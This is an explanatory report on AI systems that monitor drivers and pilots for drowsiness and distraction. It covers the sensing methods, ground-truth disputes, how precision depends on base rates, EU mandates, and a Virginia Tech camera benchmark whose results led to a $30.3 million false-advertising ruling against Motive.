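# AI systems that monitor drivers and pilots for safety, and how to oversee them

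## What the systems are and where they are used

A driver monitoring system consists of sensors and software that estimate whether a driver is drowsy, distracted or otherwise unfit to drive at that moment. Carmakers have sold simple versions since 2007, trucking companies add them to vehicles they already run, and airlines apply related methods to how pilots fly and sleep. These systems exist because tired and inattentive people crash, though it is hard to establish how often. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British agency that sets driver and vehicle standards, reports that fatigue is recorded as a factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions in British police records, and cites estimates of 10% to 25% for all collisions in Europe. Police who arrive after a crash can seldom tell whether the driver was nodding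 off, so the British figure is almost certainly too low. In the United States, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), 5,340 people died in large-truck crashes in 2024, and federal rules allow a truck driver up to 11 hours at the wheel.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a truck driver's eyes close on a motorway at night. The system's sensor is a dashboard camera that films the driver's face in infrared, so darkness makes little difference. Its images go to a classifier, software trained on large collections of images to sort them into categories such as eyes open, eyes closed or looking away. Because everyone blinks, the system also needs a threshold, the point at which a reading triggers an alert. The system sold by EROAD (2025), a fleet technology company, vibrates the seat when the driver blinks repeatedly or the eyes stay shut for more than 1.5 seconds, during which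 a truck at 90 km/h covers nearly 40 metres.

The unit first alerts only the driver, by shaking the seat and often making a loud sound. It then sends a recording of the event to a review centre, where staff check the clips that the software has flagged. According to Caterpillar's *Driver Safety System (DSS)* page, advisers on duty around the clock confirm and classify each event, then start the customer's plan for dealing with it. EROAD's contractor phones the fleet's management if the event is genuine and can add a note to the fleet's records if it is not.

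The employer is the last to act on an alert. The NZ Herald reported that when Seeing Machines brought an early system to New Zealand, staff at its Arizona office would alert the trucking company's dispatchers, who could then contact the driver. With the firm's current product, Guardian, a fleet manager can review events on a web portal and, according to Deans and colleagues, order the driver to take a break or end the shift.

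Makers set these links differently, and some leave several of them out. The RVS-350, a unit that attaches to the windscreen with a suction cup, has no internet connection, so its last link is an alarm in the cab. The alarm sounds after the driver's eyes have been closed for two seconds, or four to seven if the driver was talking or moving about just before they closed. The longer wait presumably spares drivers some unnecessary alarms, but in seven seconds a truck at 90 km/h could travel 175 metres with nobody watching the road.

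### Factory-fitted and aftermarket systems

Whether an alert reaches the employer depends mostly on who installed the system. Factory-fitted systems usually warn only the driver. Volvo's 2007 system used a forward-facing camera to check how steadily the car held its lane. In 2009, Mercedes-Benz introduced software that analysed steering movements and more than 70 other parameters, and displayed a coffee-cup symbol when the driver seemed tired. By 2018, some production cars had cameras pointed at the driver's face.

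European Union law prevents employers from seeing the data that factory-fitted drowsiness and distraction warning systems process. Under Article 6 of the General Safety Regulation (European Union, 2022, consolidated version), these systems must work in a closed loop, delete the data immediately after processing and never make them available to third parties. According to an explanatory note in a Council of the European Union document, a distraction warning system may use a camera but may not identify the person in front of it.

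Aftermarket systems, which fleets add to existing vehicles, usually report to the employer as well as warning the driver. The RVS-350 is one exception. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes another, a dash camera from Speedir that runs without an internet or cloud connection. Some products don't rely on a camera. *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* lists a cap that reads brain activity through electrodes and a pair of glasses that tracks the eyelids. Buyers have little evidence for comparing aftermarket products. Deans and colleagues found no independent performance data for any of them and no standard test that could produce such data.

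### What the systems do, and with how much authority

"Monitoring" covers three different jobs. The first is detecting a person's current state, such as whether a driver is falling asleep. A detector is judged by comparing its output with the driver's actual condition at the time. The second is predicting accidents, either with a risk score that ranks drivers by their chance of a future crash or with a fatigue model that estimates alertness from sleep, time awake and time of day. Only later crashes can show whether a risk score works. The third is recording behaviour for someone to review afterwards, which mainly raises the questions of who sees the recording and what they may do with it.

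Products often combine these jobs. Deans and colleagues list the features of five aftermarket systems, including a live fatigue-risk score shown to the driver and a ranking of drivers by the distance they have travelled "at risk". Such a ranking adds up past detections, and it may not predict who will crash next year even if those detections are accurate. Company policy matters as much as the hardware, because two fleets can use the same camera in different ways. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks trucking companies whether they record continuously or only around events, whether they use footage for coaching or for discipline, and whether drivers get a privacy mode when off duty.

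Systems also differ in how much authority they have over the person, and here it helps to separate four degrees.

**Warning the operator.** The system warns the driver, who can keep driving. According to Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* page, systems typically start with sounds and symbols, then vibrate the seat or pulse the brakes if the driver does not respond.

**Reporting to others.** The system reports the event to a reviewer or manager. This matters more to the driver than a louder buzzer, because the classifier's output can now affect their pay, reputation or employment.

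**Stopping the work.** The driver has to take a break or go home. In the Guardian chain, a manager makes that decision based on the alert. Software may come to handle more of this stage. *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response to In-Cab Camera Data* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the camera maker Netradyne had launched AI agents to automate the response to camera data. The company called this a shift from reporting what happened to initiating what should happen next.

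Some systems **take control**, with the vehicle acting in the driver's place. According to Deans and colleagues, a car with emergency braking and lane keeping may be able to stop safely in its lane if the driver becomes unresponsive, for example after a heart attack. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* describes a more limited response. Under a protocol that Euro NCAP, a consumer safety-rating programme, has applied since 1 January 2026, a car that detects drowsiness or distraction warns the driver and makes its own forward-collision system more sensitive.

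Errors do more harm when a system has more authority to act. A mistaken buzz briefly irritates the driver, but a mistaken stop in a motorway lane could cause a crash. A detector accurate enough to trigger a warning may therefore not be accurate enough to stop the car.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Testing a drowsiness detector requires an independent measure of when drivers were drowsy, called the ground truth. This is often the driver's own report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), for example, uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which test drivers rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) about every five minutes. If the ratings are unreliable, every figure calculated from them is unreliable too.

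The other terms are easiest to follow with the invented numbers below. Two fleets use the same detector, and each drives 1,000 hours. For simplicity, each hour counts as either drowsy or not and has at most one alert.

| Per 1,000 driving hours | Day fleet | Night fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a drowsy driver | 10 | 100 |
| Drowsy hours detected | 8 | 80 |
| Drowsy hours missed | 2 | 20 |
| False alarms | 32 | 29 |
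| Total alerts | 40 | 109 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 20% | 73% |

The base rate is how often the event occurs in the monitored population, which here is 10 times per 1,000 hours in the day fleet and 100 in the night fleet. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, and it is 80% in both fleets. A false alarm is an alert when the condition was absent. In both fleets, the detector raises one in about 3% of the hours when the driver is not drowsy. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event, and it is 20% in the day fleet and 73% in the night fleet. It is lower by day because there are far fewer drowsy hours to detect and more hours that can produce false alarms.

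A buyer can therefore learn very little from a single "accuracy" figure in a sales brochure. In the day fleet, the detector classifies 966 of 1,000 hours correctly, yet four out of five of its alerts are wrong. A device that never gave an alert would classify 990 hours correctly. Human reviewers can discard false alarms before they reach the employer, but if they see only flagged clips, they cannot recover the two drowsy hours that the software missed.

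### How widely the systems are used

Driver-facing cameras reached the largest American trucking companies about a decade ago. *There's pressure in the industry to monitor truck drivers* (Morris, 2015) reported that Swift Transportation had begun fitting them that May and was by far the largest operator to do so. Use then grew slowly, and in 2023 ATRI found that the industry still made little use of them.

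*Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (Lockridge, 2025) reported that 63% of responding fleets used in-cab cameras, up from about half in the two previous years. The share using cameras that film both the road and the driver, a closer measure of driver monitoring, rose to 35% from 25% or less. A quarter of fleets said they used some form of AI for safety, most often in cameras that detect unsafe behaviour. These percentages are rough because they come from 129 respondents who chose to take part in a trade magazine's survey, and they count fleets, not trucks. Still, adoption is probably rising. ATRI (2026) also described it as increasing in June 2026, while asking companies for the data it needed to study the cameras' effect on safety.

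**Driver monitoring has been required in all new EU cars, vans, trucks and buses since 7 July 2026**, when the last stage of a phased obligation took effect. Drowsiness warnings became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). Distraction warnings followed for new types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026. *Safer cars, safer roads* (European Commission, 2026), which announced the latest step, mentions only cars and vans. However, the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023 (European Commission, 2023) covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size, and *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (Norman, 2026) also lists trucks and buses.

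The obligation does not apply to vehicles already on the road. Vehicles with a top speed of 70 km/h or less need no drowsiness warning, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives makers of small-series and special-purpose vehicles two more years to add distraction warnings. The law does not require a camera, although The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* presented the law as requiring one. The requirements are technology-neutral, and a camera is the obvious way to meet the one on distraction.

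In March 2026, countries voting at the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted, by 35 votes to none, a distraction-warning regulation modelled on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The technology is at an earlier stage on the railways, where the Federal Railroad Administration (2026), the US rail safety regulator, has sponsored research on whether systems from cars would suit locomotive engineers.

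Aviation has no comparable published figure for cameras that watch pilots. The established practice in aviation is flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flight data to find unsafe patterns. It examines how the crew handled the aircraft but does not examine their faces.

### Why the monitor itself needs checking

In reversed oversight, an AI system checks, warns, reports on or overrides a human. Most discussion of AI oversight concerns the opposite case, in which people supervise machines. People still need to supervise the AI that does the monitoring, because it can be wrong, and people can misuse or ignore it.

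Some errors are built in. The maker of the RVS-350 specifies that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which would include a fair number of older drivers. Other errors come from configuration. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) compared three truck cameras on a test track, with funding from Motive, which makes one of them. The researchers could not test the Lytx camera on rolling stops, because Lytx had switched that alert off for all customers over false alerts. They also learned after the study that the seat-belt alert on the Samsara camera had not been properly enabled. A fleet manager with that unit would have received no seat-belt alerts and might reasonably have concluded that every driver was wearing a seat belt.

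*Research: Truck Drivers Mistrust Driver-Facing Cameras* (Wendt, 2023) reported that privacy and the potential misuse of footage were key concerns among the drivers ATRI surveyed. A camera that a company installs to catch drowsiness also films everything else a driver does in the cab, so a manager looking for grounds to discipline someone may find them in the footage. The EU's rule on immediate deletion guards against this, but once the data are deleted, nobody can check whether the warnings were right.

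A correct alert achieves nothing if people disregard it. Under the EU's drowsiness rules, a driver may switch the warnings off until the vehicle is next started. A manager can also leave a report unread. In the day fleet above, four out of five alerts are false, so a driver who disregards them is not necessarily careless.

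## Choosing what to measure

No instrument measures fatigue directly, so every monitoring system infers the driver's state from an indirect measure, such as the eyelids, the steering or the heartbeat. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, describes drowsiness as the passage between wakefulness and sleep, when thinking, behaviour, mood and bodily functions all change, and notes that no single method measures sleepiness adequately. The choice of measure largely determines how early the system can warn, which drivers it fails, and what it mistakes for fatigue.

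### Eyelid closure and PERCLOS

The best-studied stand-in is PERCLOS, the percentage of time, over a set window, that the eyes are mostly closed. Wierwille and colleagues introduced it in 1994, taking "mostly" to mean at least 80%:

PERCLOS = (time with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ length of the window) × 100%

Software that works from video divides the number of closed-eye frames by the total number of frames in the window, as *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network* describes.

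Suppose a driver's eyelids droop shut four times in one minute, for 1.5 seconds each time. The driver also blinks normally 15 times, for 0.2 seconds each. The droops add up to 6 seconds, so PERCLOS is 10%. If the blinks count too, the total is 9 seconds and PERCLOS is 15%.

Abe found that some studies calculating PERCLOS ignored closures shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, while others included every blink. Alarm levels also vary. *Fusion of Multiscale Features Via Centralized Sparse-attention Network for EEG Decoding* (2025) includes blinks and classes a driver as fatigued at 35%. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of sleep apnoea, uses 30%, or any closure of two seconds or more. A fleet manager who compares PERCLOS figures from two products may be comparing different quantities.

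PERCLOS's reputation comes largely from a 1998 experiment in which Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and repeatedly tested their reactions. PERCLOS tracked missed responses better than brain activity or blinks did. According to Abe, it also tracks missed responses to sounds, so the link isn't only due to people being unable to see with their eyes closed.

PERCLOS works poorly for some people and in some conditions. Moderate drowsiness may not raise it. In one closed-track study that Abe reviews, PERCLOS rose in drivers aged 21 to 33 after 29 hours awake but did not change in drivers aged 50 to 65. This should concern any fleet with an older workforce. PERCLOS also did not change in ten people who did two aviation-related tasks through a night without sleep. Results also depend on the device. When 22 young adults drove a simulator after a sleepless night, one product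 registered no change in eye closure and another registered an increase.

### How an infrared camera system works

The first step is to light the driver's face with small infrared lamps, which don't dazzle the driver. In a simulator experiment at Toyota, Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, mounted the camera on the steering column and synchronised the lamps with the video frames. The driver's face took up a quarter to a third of the image's width.

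Software then finds the face and places landmarks, which are points along the eyelids, mouth and jaw. From six points around each eye, it can calculate the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the opening divided by its width, which falls as the eye closes. Alternatively, it can crop the image to the eye and pass it to a trained classifier. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) trained six such classifiers on about 70,000 labelled eye images. Each outputs a probability that the eye is open, and anything below 0.5 counts as closed.

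The last step is the duration threshold that screens out blinks. At 30 frames a second, a two-second closure spans 60 consecutive frames. To keep up, the hardware has to process each pair of eyes in about 33 milliseconds. Only two of Florez-Zela's six classifiers were that fast on the kind of small computer that could fit in a vehicle.

Each step can fail. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) reported that early PERCLOS cameras worked poorly in reflected sunlight and in darkness, and could not distinguish a driver checking a side mirror from one whose eyes were shut. Infrared lamps help in darkness, but sunlight also contains infrared, and some sunglasses block infrared. A 2026 review, *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, reports that the performance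 of visual measures can still drop by more than 40% in poor light or when part of the face is covered.

A fixed cut-off for eye aspect ratio may classify a wide-awake driver's narrow eyes as closed. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for each person. Looking down is harder to handle, because the upper eyelids drop when someone reads a phone in their lap. The software may then report drowsiness in a driver who is alert but distracted. The driver does need a warning, but a manager who reads the report would wrongly conclude that the driver was short of sleep.

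### Blinks, gaze and attention

Systems that measure blink dynamics try to warn of drowsiness earlier than PERCLOS can. A drowsy person's blinks tend to become slower and longer before the eyelids droop for seconds at a time. Software measures the length and speed of each blink, then compares recent blinks with a threshold or with the driver's own baseline. This requires a fast camera, since a 0.2-second blink fills only two frames at ten frames a second. It also requires some knowledge of the individual, because people blink differently, as *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) points out.

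Monitoring systems use gaze and head pose mainly to detect distraction. The software estimates the direction of the eyes, or of the head if it cannot track the eyes, and assigns that direction to a zone such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the road, and the system issues a warning if the timer reaches a set limit. A shorter limit triggers warnings sooner but also flags more ordinary mirror checks.

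Distraction of this kind is easier to define than drowsiness because the glance away from the road is the event being measured. Two people watching the same footage can agree on when the driver's eyes left the road and when they returned. Drowsiness develops gradually, so there is no single frame in which a tired driver becomes unfit to drive.

However, a driver can look at the road without attending to it. This is called cognitive distraction, and its causes include hands-free phone calls and family worries. A gaze timer would class such a driver as attentive. A steady gaze can even be a sign of drowsiness. On the scale that Uchiyama and colleagues used to rate drowsiness from video, staring blankly at a single point is one sign of a very drowsy driver.

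Training data often leave out cognitive distraction. *MultiMental-IAS* (Gül, Singh and Naik, 2026) recorded 23 people in a driving simulator and produced the "distracted" state by having them glance away and use the infotainment screen. A classifier trained on those recordings could learn to recognize glancing away but would have little chance to learn to recognize daydreaming. Buyers should read "distraction detection" as "detection of looking away" unless the vendor can show otherwise.

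### Steering and lane position

A system can also measure how the vehicle moves instead of monitoring the driver's face. Sunglasses and face shape then don't affect the measurements, and vehicles often already have the sensors.

*Steering behavior-based fatigue detection* (Kumar, 2025), a master's thesis carried out with Volvo's truck division, shows how steering data can be turned into an alert. The data came from 44 drives by 27 drivers on a five-kilometre test track. Kumar filtered out the slow movements that follow bends in the road, then counted how many times per minute the driver reversed the steering wheel. As drivers became sleepier, they made fewer small corrections of under 3 degrees and more large ones of over 6 degrees. They probably let small errors build up and then corrected them all at once.

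The better of Kumar's two methods takes up to 30 minutes to learn how much a driver's corrections normally vary. It then looks for unusual falls in small corrections alongside unusual rises in large ones. The stricter version requires at least three such changes within five minutes and gives its warning five minutes later. It detected about 65% of the drowsy driving and gave two false alarms in 27 non-drowsy cases. A simpler model that applied one fixed threshold to everyone wrongly flagged at least 60% of the non-drowsy data.

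Personal thresholds clearly helped, but a driver who sets off exhausted gets no warning during the learning period, and the system may learn exhausted steering as that driver's normal. The method also works only above about 65 km/h, which excludes most city deliveries. When a lane-keeping system does some of the steering, the signal presumably provides less information about the driver.

Lane position changes even later. In Kumar's data, large changes in steering angle appeared as drivers' self-ratings on the KSS rose from 6 to 7, but lane position shifted markedly only from 8 upward, when a driver is already making an effort to stay awake. Lane measures also depend on visible markings.

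Kumar acknowledges that the steering method cannot separate drowsiness from distraction. This is unsurprising, because Markkula and Engström, the Volvo researchers whose measure Kumar adopted, designed it to assess how visual and mental tasks affect drivers. The confusion may not matter much for a warning in the cab, but an employer deciding whether to change a driver's shifts or take away their phone needs to know which problem the driver has.

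### Heart and brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software measures the strength of this activity in different frequency bands, and stronger activity in the alpha band (about 8 to 12 cycles a second) or the theta band (4 to 8) suggests drowsiness. In *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, Åkerstedt (2024) recalls recording train drivers' EEG at night and finding particularly strong alpha activity when they dozed off, including when one drove through a red signal.

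Sources disagree about whether EEG can give early warning of fatigue. According to the 2026 review of deep-learning detectors, EEG can reveal fatigue before any visible sign. Optalert, a company that sells an eyelid-based measure, says that EEG cannot reliably quantify impairment in its early stages. Either way, vibration and movement disturb the signal, brain activity varies widely between people, and few drivers would wear electrodes for an 11-hour shift.

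Heart rate, breathing and sweat are easier to record. Software extracts features such as variation in the time between heartbeats, and a classifier uses them to assign a level of drowsiness. Fine distinctions are difficult. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes one experiment that reached 91% accuracy with three levels of drowsiness but 67% with five.

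The body reacts differently to different kinds of tiredness. In *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025) compared four datasets and found that breathing was faster with fatigue after exercise but slower with drowsiness on a monotonous drive. They identified a few signs as robust across all four datasets, including shallower breathing, but in their model of the monotonous drive, drowsiness went with deeper breathing. A heart or breathing monitor trained on sleep-deprived students might therefore fail with a well-rested but bored driver.

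### Short reaction-time tests

In the psychomotor vigilance test, a person responds as quickly as possible each time a signal appears, usually for ten minutes. The test mainly measures reaction speed and the number of lapses, which are very slow or missing responses. The National Academies describe the test as an accepted standard in sleep research, with shorter versions that take about three and five minutes.

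An employer could compare a driver's test result with the same driver's well-rested baseline and delay the shift if the result is much worse. This gives the earliest warning of any measure, because it comes before the vehicle moves. But nobody can take the test while driving, and a good result at 6 p.m. does not show how alert the driver will be at 4 a.m. A fatigue model is meant to estimate that later alertness.

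### The dispute over ground truth

Researchers disagree about which ground truth to judge these measures against. The main candidates are EEG, lapses in performance, the driver's own rating, and an expert's rating of video.

Åkerstedt, who helped create the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), argues for self-rating. He and his colleagues defined the top rating, 9, as a state that anyone would recognise. In their road studies, drivers who gave themselves a 9 had a 25% chance of crossing a lane marking within five minutes. He reports that self-ratings were consistently the most sensitive indicator of worsening performance, especially in driving.

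Critics say that asking drivers to rate their sleepiness wakes them up, and that one driver may give a 6 to the same level of sleepiness that another rates an 8. The sleep-apnoea study found that drowsiness measured from eye closure was associated with accidents in a simulator, while self-rated sleepiness was not.

Expert rating avoids interrupting the driver. Uchiyama and colleagues had three raters watch five-second clips and score each from 1 (not drowsy) to 5 (extremely drowsy). The 17 drivers also rated themselves on the KSS, and the researchers compared several measures with both sets of ratings. The table gives ordinary correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, calculated from the averages in the paper.

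| Measure | Agreement with video raters | Agreement with KSS |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving within the lane | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| PERCLOS | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Slow eye movements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EEG alpha power | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| EEG theta power | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The same detector can look good or mediocre depending on the ground truth it is compared with. A vendor with a PERCLOS camera could truthfully report a correlation of 0.79 or 0.50 from the same drives.

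PERCLOS matched the raters' scores better partly because the raters were also looking at the drivers' eyelids. But weaving also matched their scores better, and they could not see the road, so the eyelids cannot be the whole explanation. Averaging many scores from three people probably removes noise that remains in a single self-rating. However, all the drivers were in their twenties, and none wore glasses.

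EEG can also mislead when the fatigue labels are based on another measure. The public dataset SEED-VIG contains EEG recordings from 23 people in a driving simulator, but its labels come from PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure. An EEG detector that scores well on this dataset has learned to predict eyelid closure, which a camera could have measured without electrodes.

Performance lapses are the measure closest to what an employer cares about, which is whether the driver is about to make a dangerous mistake. They are also the hardest to collect, because serious lapses are rare in normal driving. Researchers have to keep people awake all night and put them in a simulator or on a closed track.

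Commercial interests complicate the dispute. Optalert's *Driver drowsiness ground truths compared* argues that the best ground truth is the Johns Drowsiness Scale, which Optalert developed and sells. It cites a track study in which drivers had been awake for 32 to 34 hours. With cut-offs set to catch every dangerous case, the company's scale gave false alerts 6% of the time and the KSS 18%. That is a real advantage, but it comes from a single study that Optalert chose, and the drivers were extremely tired. In an independent review, Abe concludes that no single index is best for detecting drowsiness in real driving. Uchiyama and colleagues also have interests, since most of them worked for Toyota companies and they propose automating the video ratings with AI.

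A buyer can leave this dispute unsettled but should ask which ground truth a vendor used to produce its figures. Agreement with two unrelated measures, such as video ratings and lane departures, is much stronger evidence than a high score against the vendor's own scale.

### Whether detectors transfer to new people and cameras

Before 2025, many papers reported accuracy above 90%, often for systems trained and tested on images of the same people. Newer studies that test on people who weren't in the training data find much weaker results.

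Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, trained simple eye-closure models on three drivers and tested them on a fourth, with each driver held out in turn. The best average accuracy was 57.6%, while answering "drowsy" every time would have scored about 53%. An earlier study had reported 96.2% on the same dataset without keeping the training and test drivers separate. That difference probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because four drivers is a tiny sample and the earlier model was more sophisticated.

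In one study, Gül and colleagues tested models on both familiar and new drivers. The models classified drivers into six states, including drowsy, distracted and stressed. The researchers scored them with macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and precision for each state and averages the results; guessing would give about 0.17. The best score was 0.94 for drivers whose other recordings the model had trained on, and 0.485 for new drivers. Fleets regularly hire new drivers, so the lower figure is the relevant one unless the system calibrates itself to each driver.

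Changing the dataset can be just as damaging. Florez-Zela's six eye classifiers scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on new people from the original dataset, but between 0.21 and 0.78 on a dataset filmed in more natural conditions. Some of the drop is due to labeling, because one dataset marks closed eyes and the other marks blinks. Still, the nearly identical original scores were a poor guide to which classifier to buy, since performance on the second dataset varied so widely. Training on that dataset greatly improved some classifiers and made at least one slightly worse.

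Moving the camera can also substantially degrade the recognition of driver activities, as *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) notes. The paper proposes a way to adapt a model to a new view. If a fleet mounts the same unit in different places in different cabs, the unit may work better in some cabs than in others.

Some of the training data are also acted. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) describes the dataset that Ajayi and colleagues used, in which people sat on a chair playing a driving game while researchers guided them through expressions such as yawning and slow blinking. People pretending to be sleepy may exaggerate signs that a drowsy driver would try to suppress.

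Transfer sometimes succeeds. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) took a model that describes images in words and trained it on detailed accounts of what drivers were doing. On a second dataset it scored 76, against 66 for a model without that training. Visible actions may transfer better than an inner state such as drowsiness, since drinking from a bottle looks much the same whoever does it. A buyer should give little weight to a drowsiness result unless it comes from drivers new to the system, filmed from where the camera will sit.

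## Testing how accurately fatigue and distraction are detected

A detector that works on drivers who weren't in its training data, filmed from the right position, may still give mostly false alarms in a fleet whose drivers are rarely drowsy or distracted.

### Why the same device looks worse in a safer fleet

The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform in two fleets if it caught 90% of real events and gave one false alarm per 100 driving hours. The event rates are similar to those reported in field trials of monitoring.

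| Per 1,000 driving hours | Events common | Events rare |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 56 | 1.3 |
| Detected | 50.4 | 1.2 |
| Missed | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 83% | 10% |

The calculation behind the last row is:

precision = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ (sensitivity × event rate + false-alarm rate)

The two fleets differ only in how often events occur, but about nine in ten alerts are wrong in the safer fleet. To reach 83% precision there, the detector could give only about one false alarm every 4,300 hours.

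If drivers become less drowsy, perhaps because the system is working, precision falls even though the device has not changed. A manager who tracks only precision might conclude that the software has got worse. A vendor could also raise a product's precision by testing it on exhausted night drivers. Sensitivity and false alarms per 100 driving hours are fairer comparisons, although they also vary somewhat with lighting, routes and drivers.

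Sensitivity is also hard to measure when events are rare. At 1.3 events per 1,000 hours, a fleet would need about 23,000 driving hours to record 30 real events. If the detector caught 27 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

### The Virginia Tech test of three truck cameras

Testers can stage events rather than wait a long time for them to occur. In spring 2023, Camden and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute mounted cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx side by side in one truck and had one driver perform six unsafe behaviours on a closed track. Motive, which sponsored the test, chose the behaviours. The driver repeated each one 15 times by day, 15 times at night and nine times at twilight. The researchers rotated the cameras through three windscreen positions so that no product always had the best one.

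A trial counted as a success if the camera gave the correct alert in the cab. The success rates were:

| Staged behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone raised | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | Alert switched off |
| No seat belt | 100% | Alert not enabled | 100% |

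Detection was much worse in the dark. The Lytx camera detected 73% of phone calls by day but none at night or twilight. Neither Lytx nor Samsara gave any alerts for texting in the lap after the light faded, and Motive's alert rate for it fell from 67% by day to 40% at night. Camera position also affected detection of both kinds of texting, even though all three positions met the vendors' installation rules.

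Some of the recorded failures may be due more to the cameras' settings than to poor detection. In the close-following trials, the driver aimed to stay about one second behind the car in front, which was also the threshold for the Motive and Samsara alerts, so a slightly larger gap would not trigger them. The Samsara camera also required 15 seconds of close following, compared with four for Lytx. When the cameras did alert, Samsara took 26 seconds on average and Lytx took 13. Camden and colleagues caution that a faster alert is not necessarily better, since customers can often adjust the thresholds, and some do so because drivers complain of too many alerts.

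Many alerts that sounded in the cab never reached the dashboard, the web page where a manager reviews events. The Lytx camera warned the driver in 28% of the phone-call trials, but in 23% of trials the warning sounded only in the cab, so about four-fifths of the calls it detected left no record for the manager. Each vendor has its own rule for what goes on the dashboard, and some may log a behaviour only when the driver repeats it. If a fleet compares two products by their dashboard counts, the difference may come from these rules rather than from how well each product detects the behaviour.

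The test's largest gap is its handling of false alarms, which the researchers noted but did not study in depth or count against a camera's score. A camera that played a phone warning every few seconds, whatever the driver was doing, would have scored 100% on all three phone tasks. Lytx also got no credit for switching off its error-prone stop-sign alert, though that may have been a sensible decision.

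The test also did not cover drowsiness or measure whether alerts changed anyone's driving. The only driver was a white man who wore glasses, and for the seat-belt trials he put on a white shirt to contrast with the dark belt. Repeating a task 39 times shows how consistently a camera responds to him, but not how it would respond to other drivers. The institute revised the report in August 2023 and again in October 2025.

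### How the results led to a $30.3 million award

According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026), a Motive press release summarised the results by stating that the company's camera had successfully alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86% of the time, against 21% for Samsara's.

Those figures match a simple average over the six behaviours, with Samsara scoring zero for the seat-belt alert that nobody had properly enabled. Without the seat-belt trials, the averages are 83% for Motive and 26% for Samsara. The advertised figures also appear to include events that appeared only on the dashboard, although the release referred to alerting drivers. Counting only alerts in the cab, with the seat-belt trials included, gives 81% and 20%. Motive scores higher in every version, by a factor of about three to four.

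Samsara sued in January 2024. It argued that the researchers had failed to account for false positives, had used different settings across the cameras, and had tested phone detection with Samsara's "Mobile Usage" feature off (Lockridge, 2024, *Motive Countersues Samsara Over Intellectual Property Claims*). Camden and colleagues wrote that they had checked with each vendor that the relevant alerts were on. Motive says Samsara declined an invitation to take part in the test, but Samsara says it learned of the study only when the results came out.

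In February 2026 a private arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million and a permanent injunction. Motive removed the study from its website and posted a corrective statement, according to FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle*. The statement concerns Motive's claims that the Virginia Tech test and another by Strategy Analytics showed its camera was three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara's. The arbitrator ruled those claims "literally false" under US advertising law.

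Samsara's chief legal officer, Adam Eltoukhy, said Motive had committed fraud and misled customers, and called on Motive to let the public see the ruling. Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told employees the decision was not what the company had expected. He said Motive had commissioned the studies because customers need to compare cameras, and that customers choose Motive after months of testing in their own vehicles. In the same month, the US International Trade Commission cleared Motive of infringing Samsara's patents. Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case* reported that Motive was still pursuing its own false-advertising case against Samsara.

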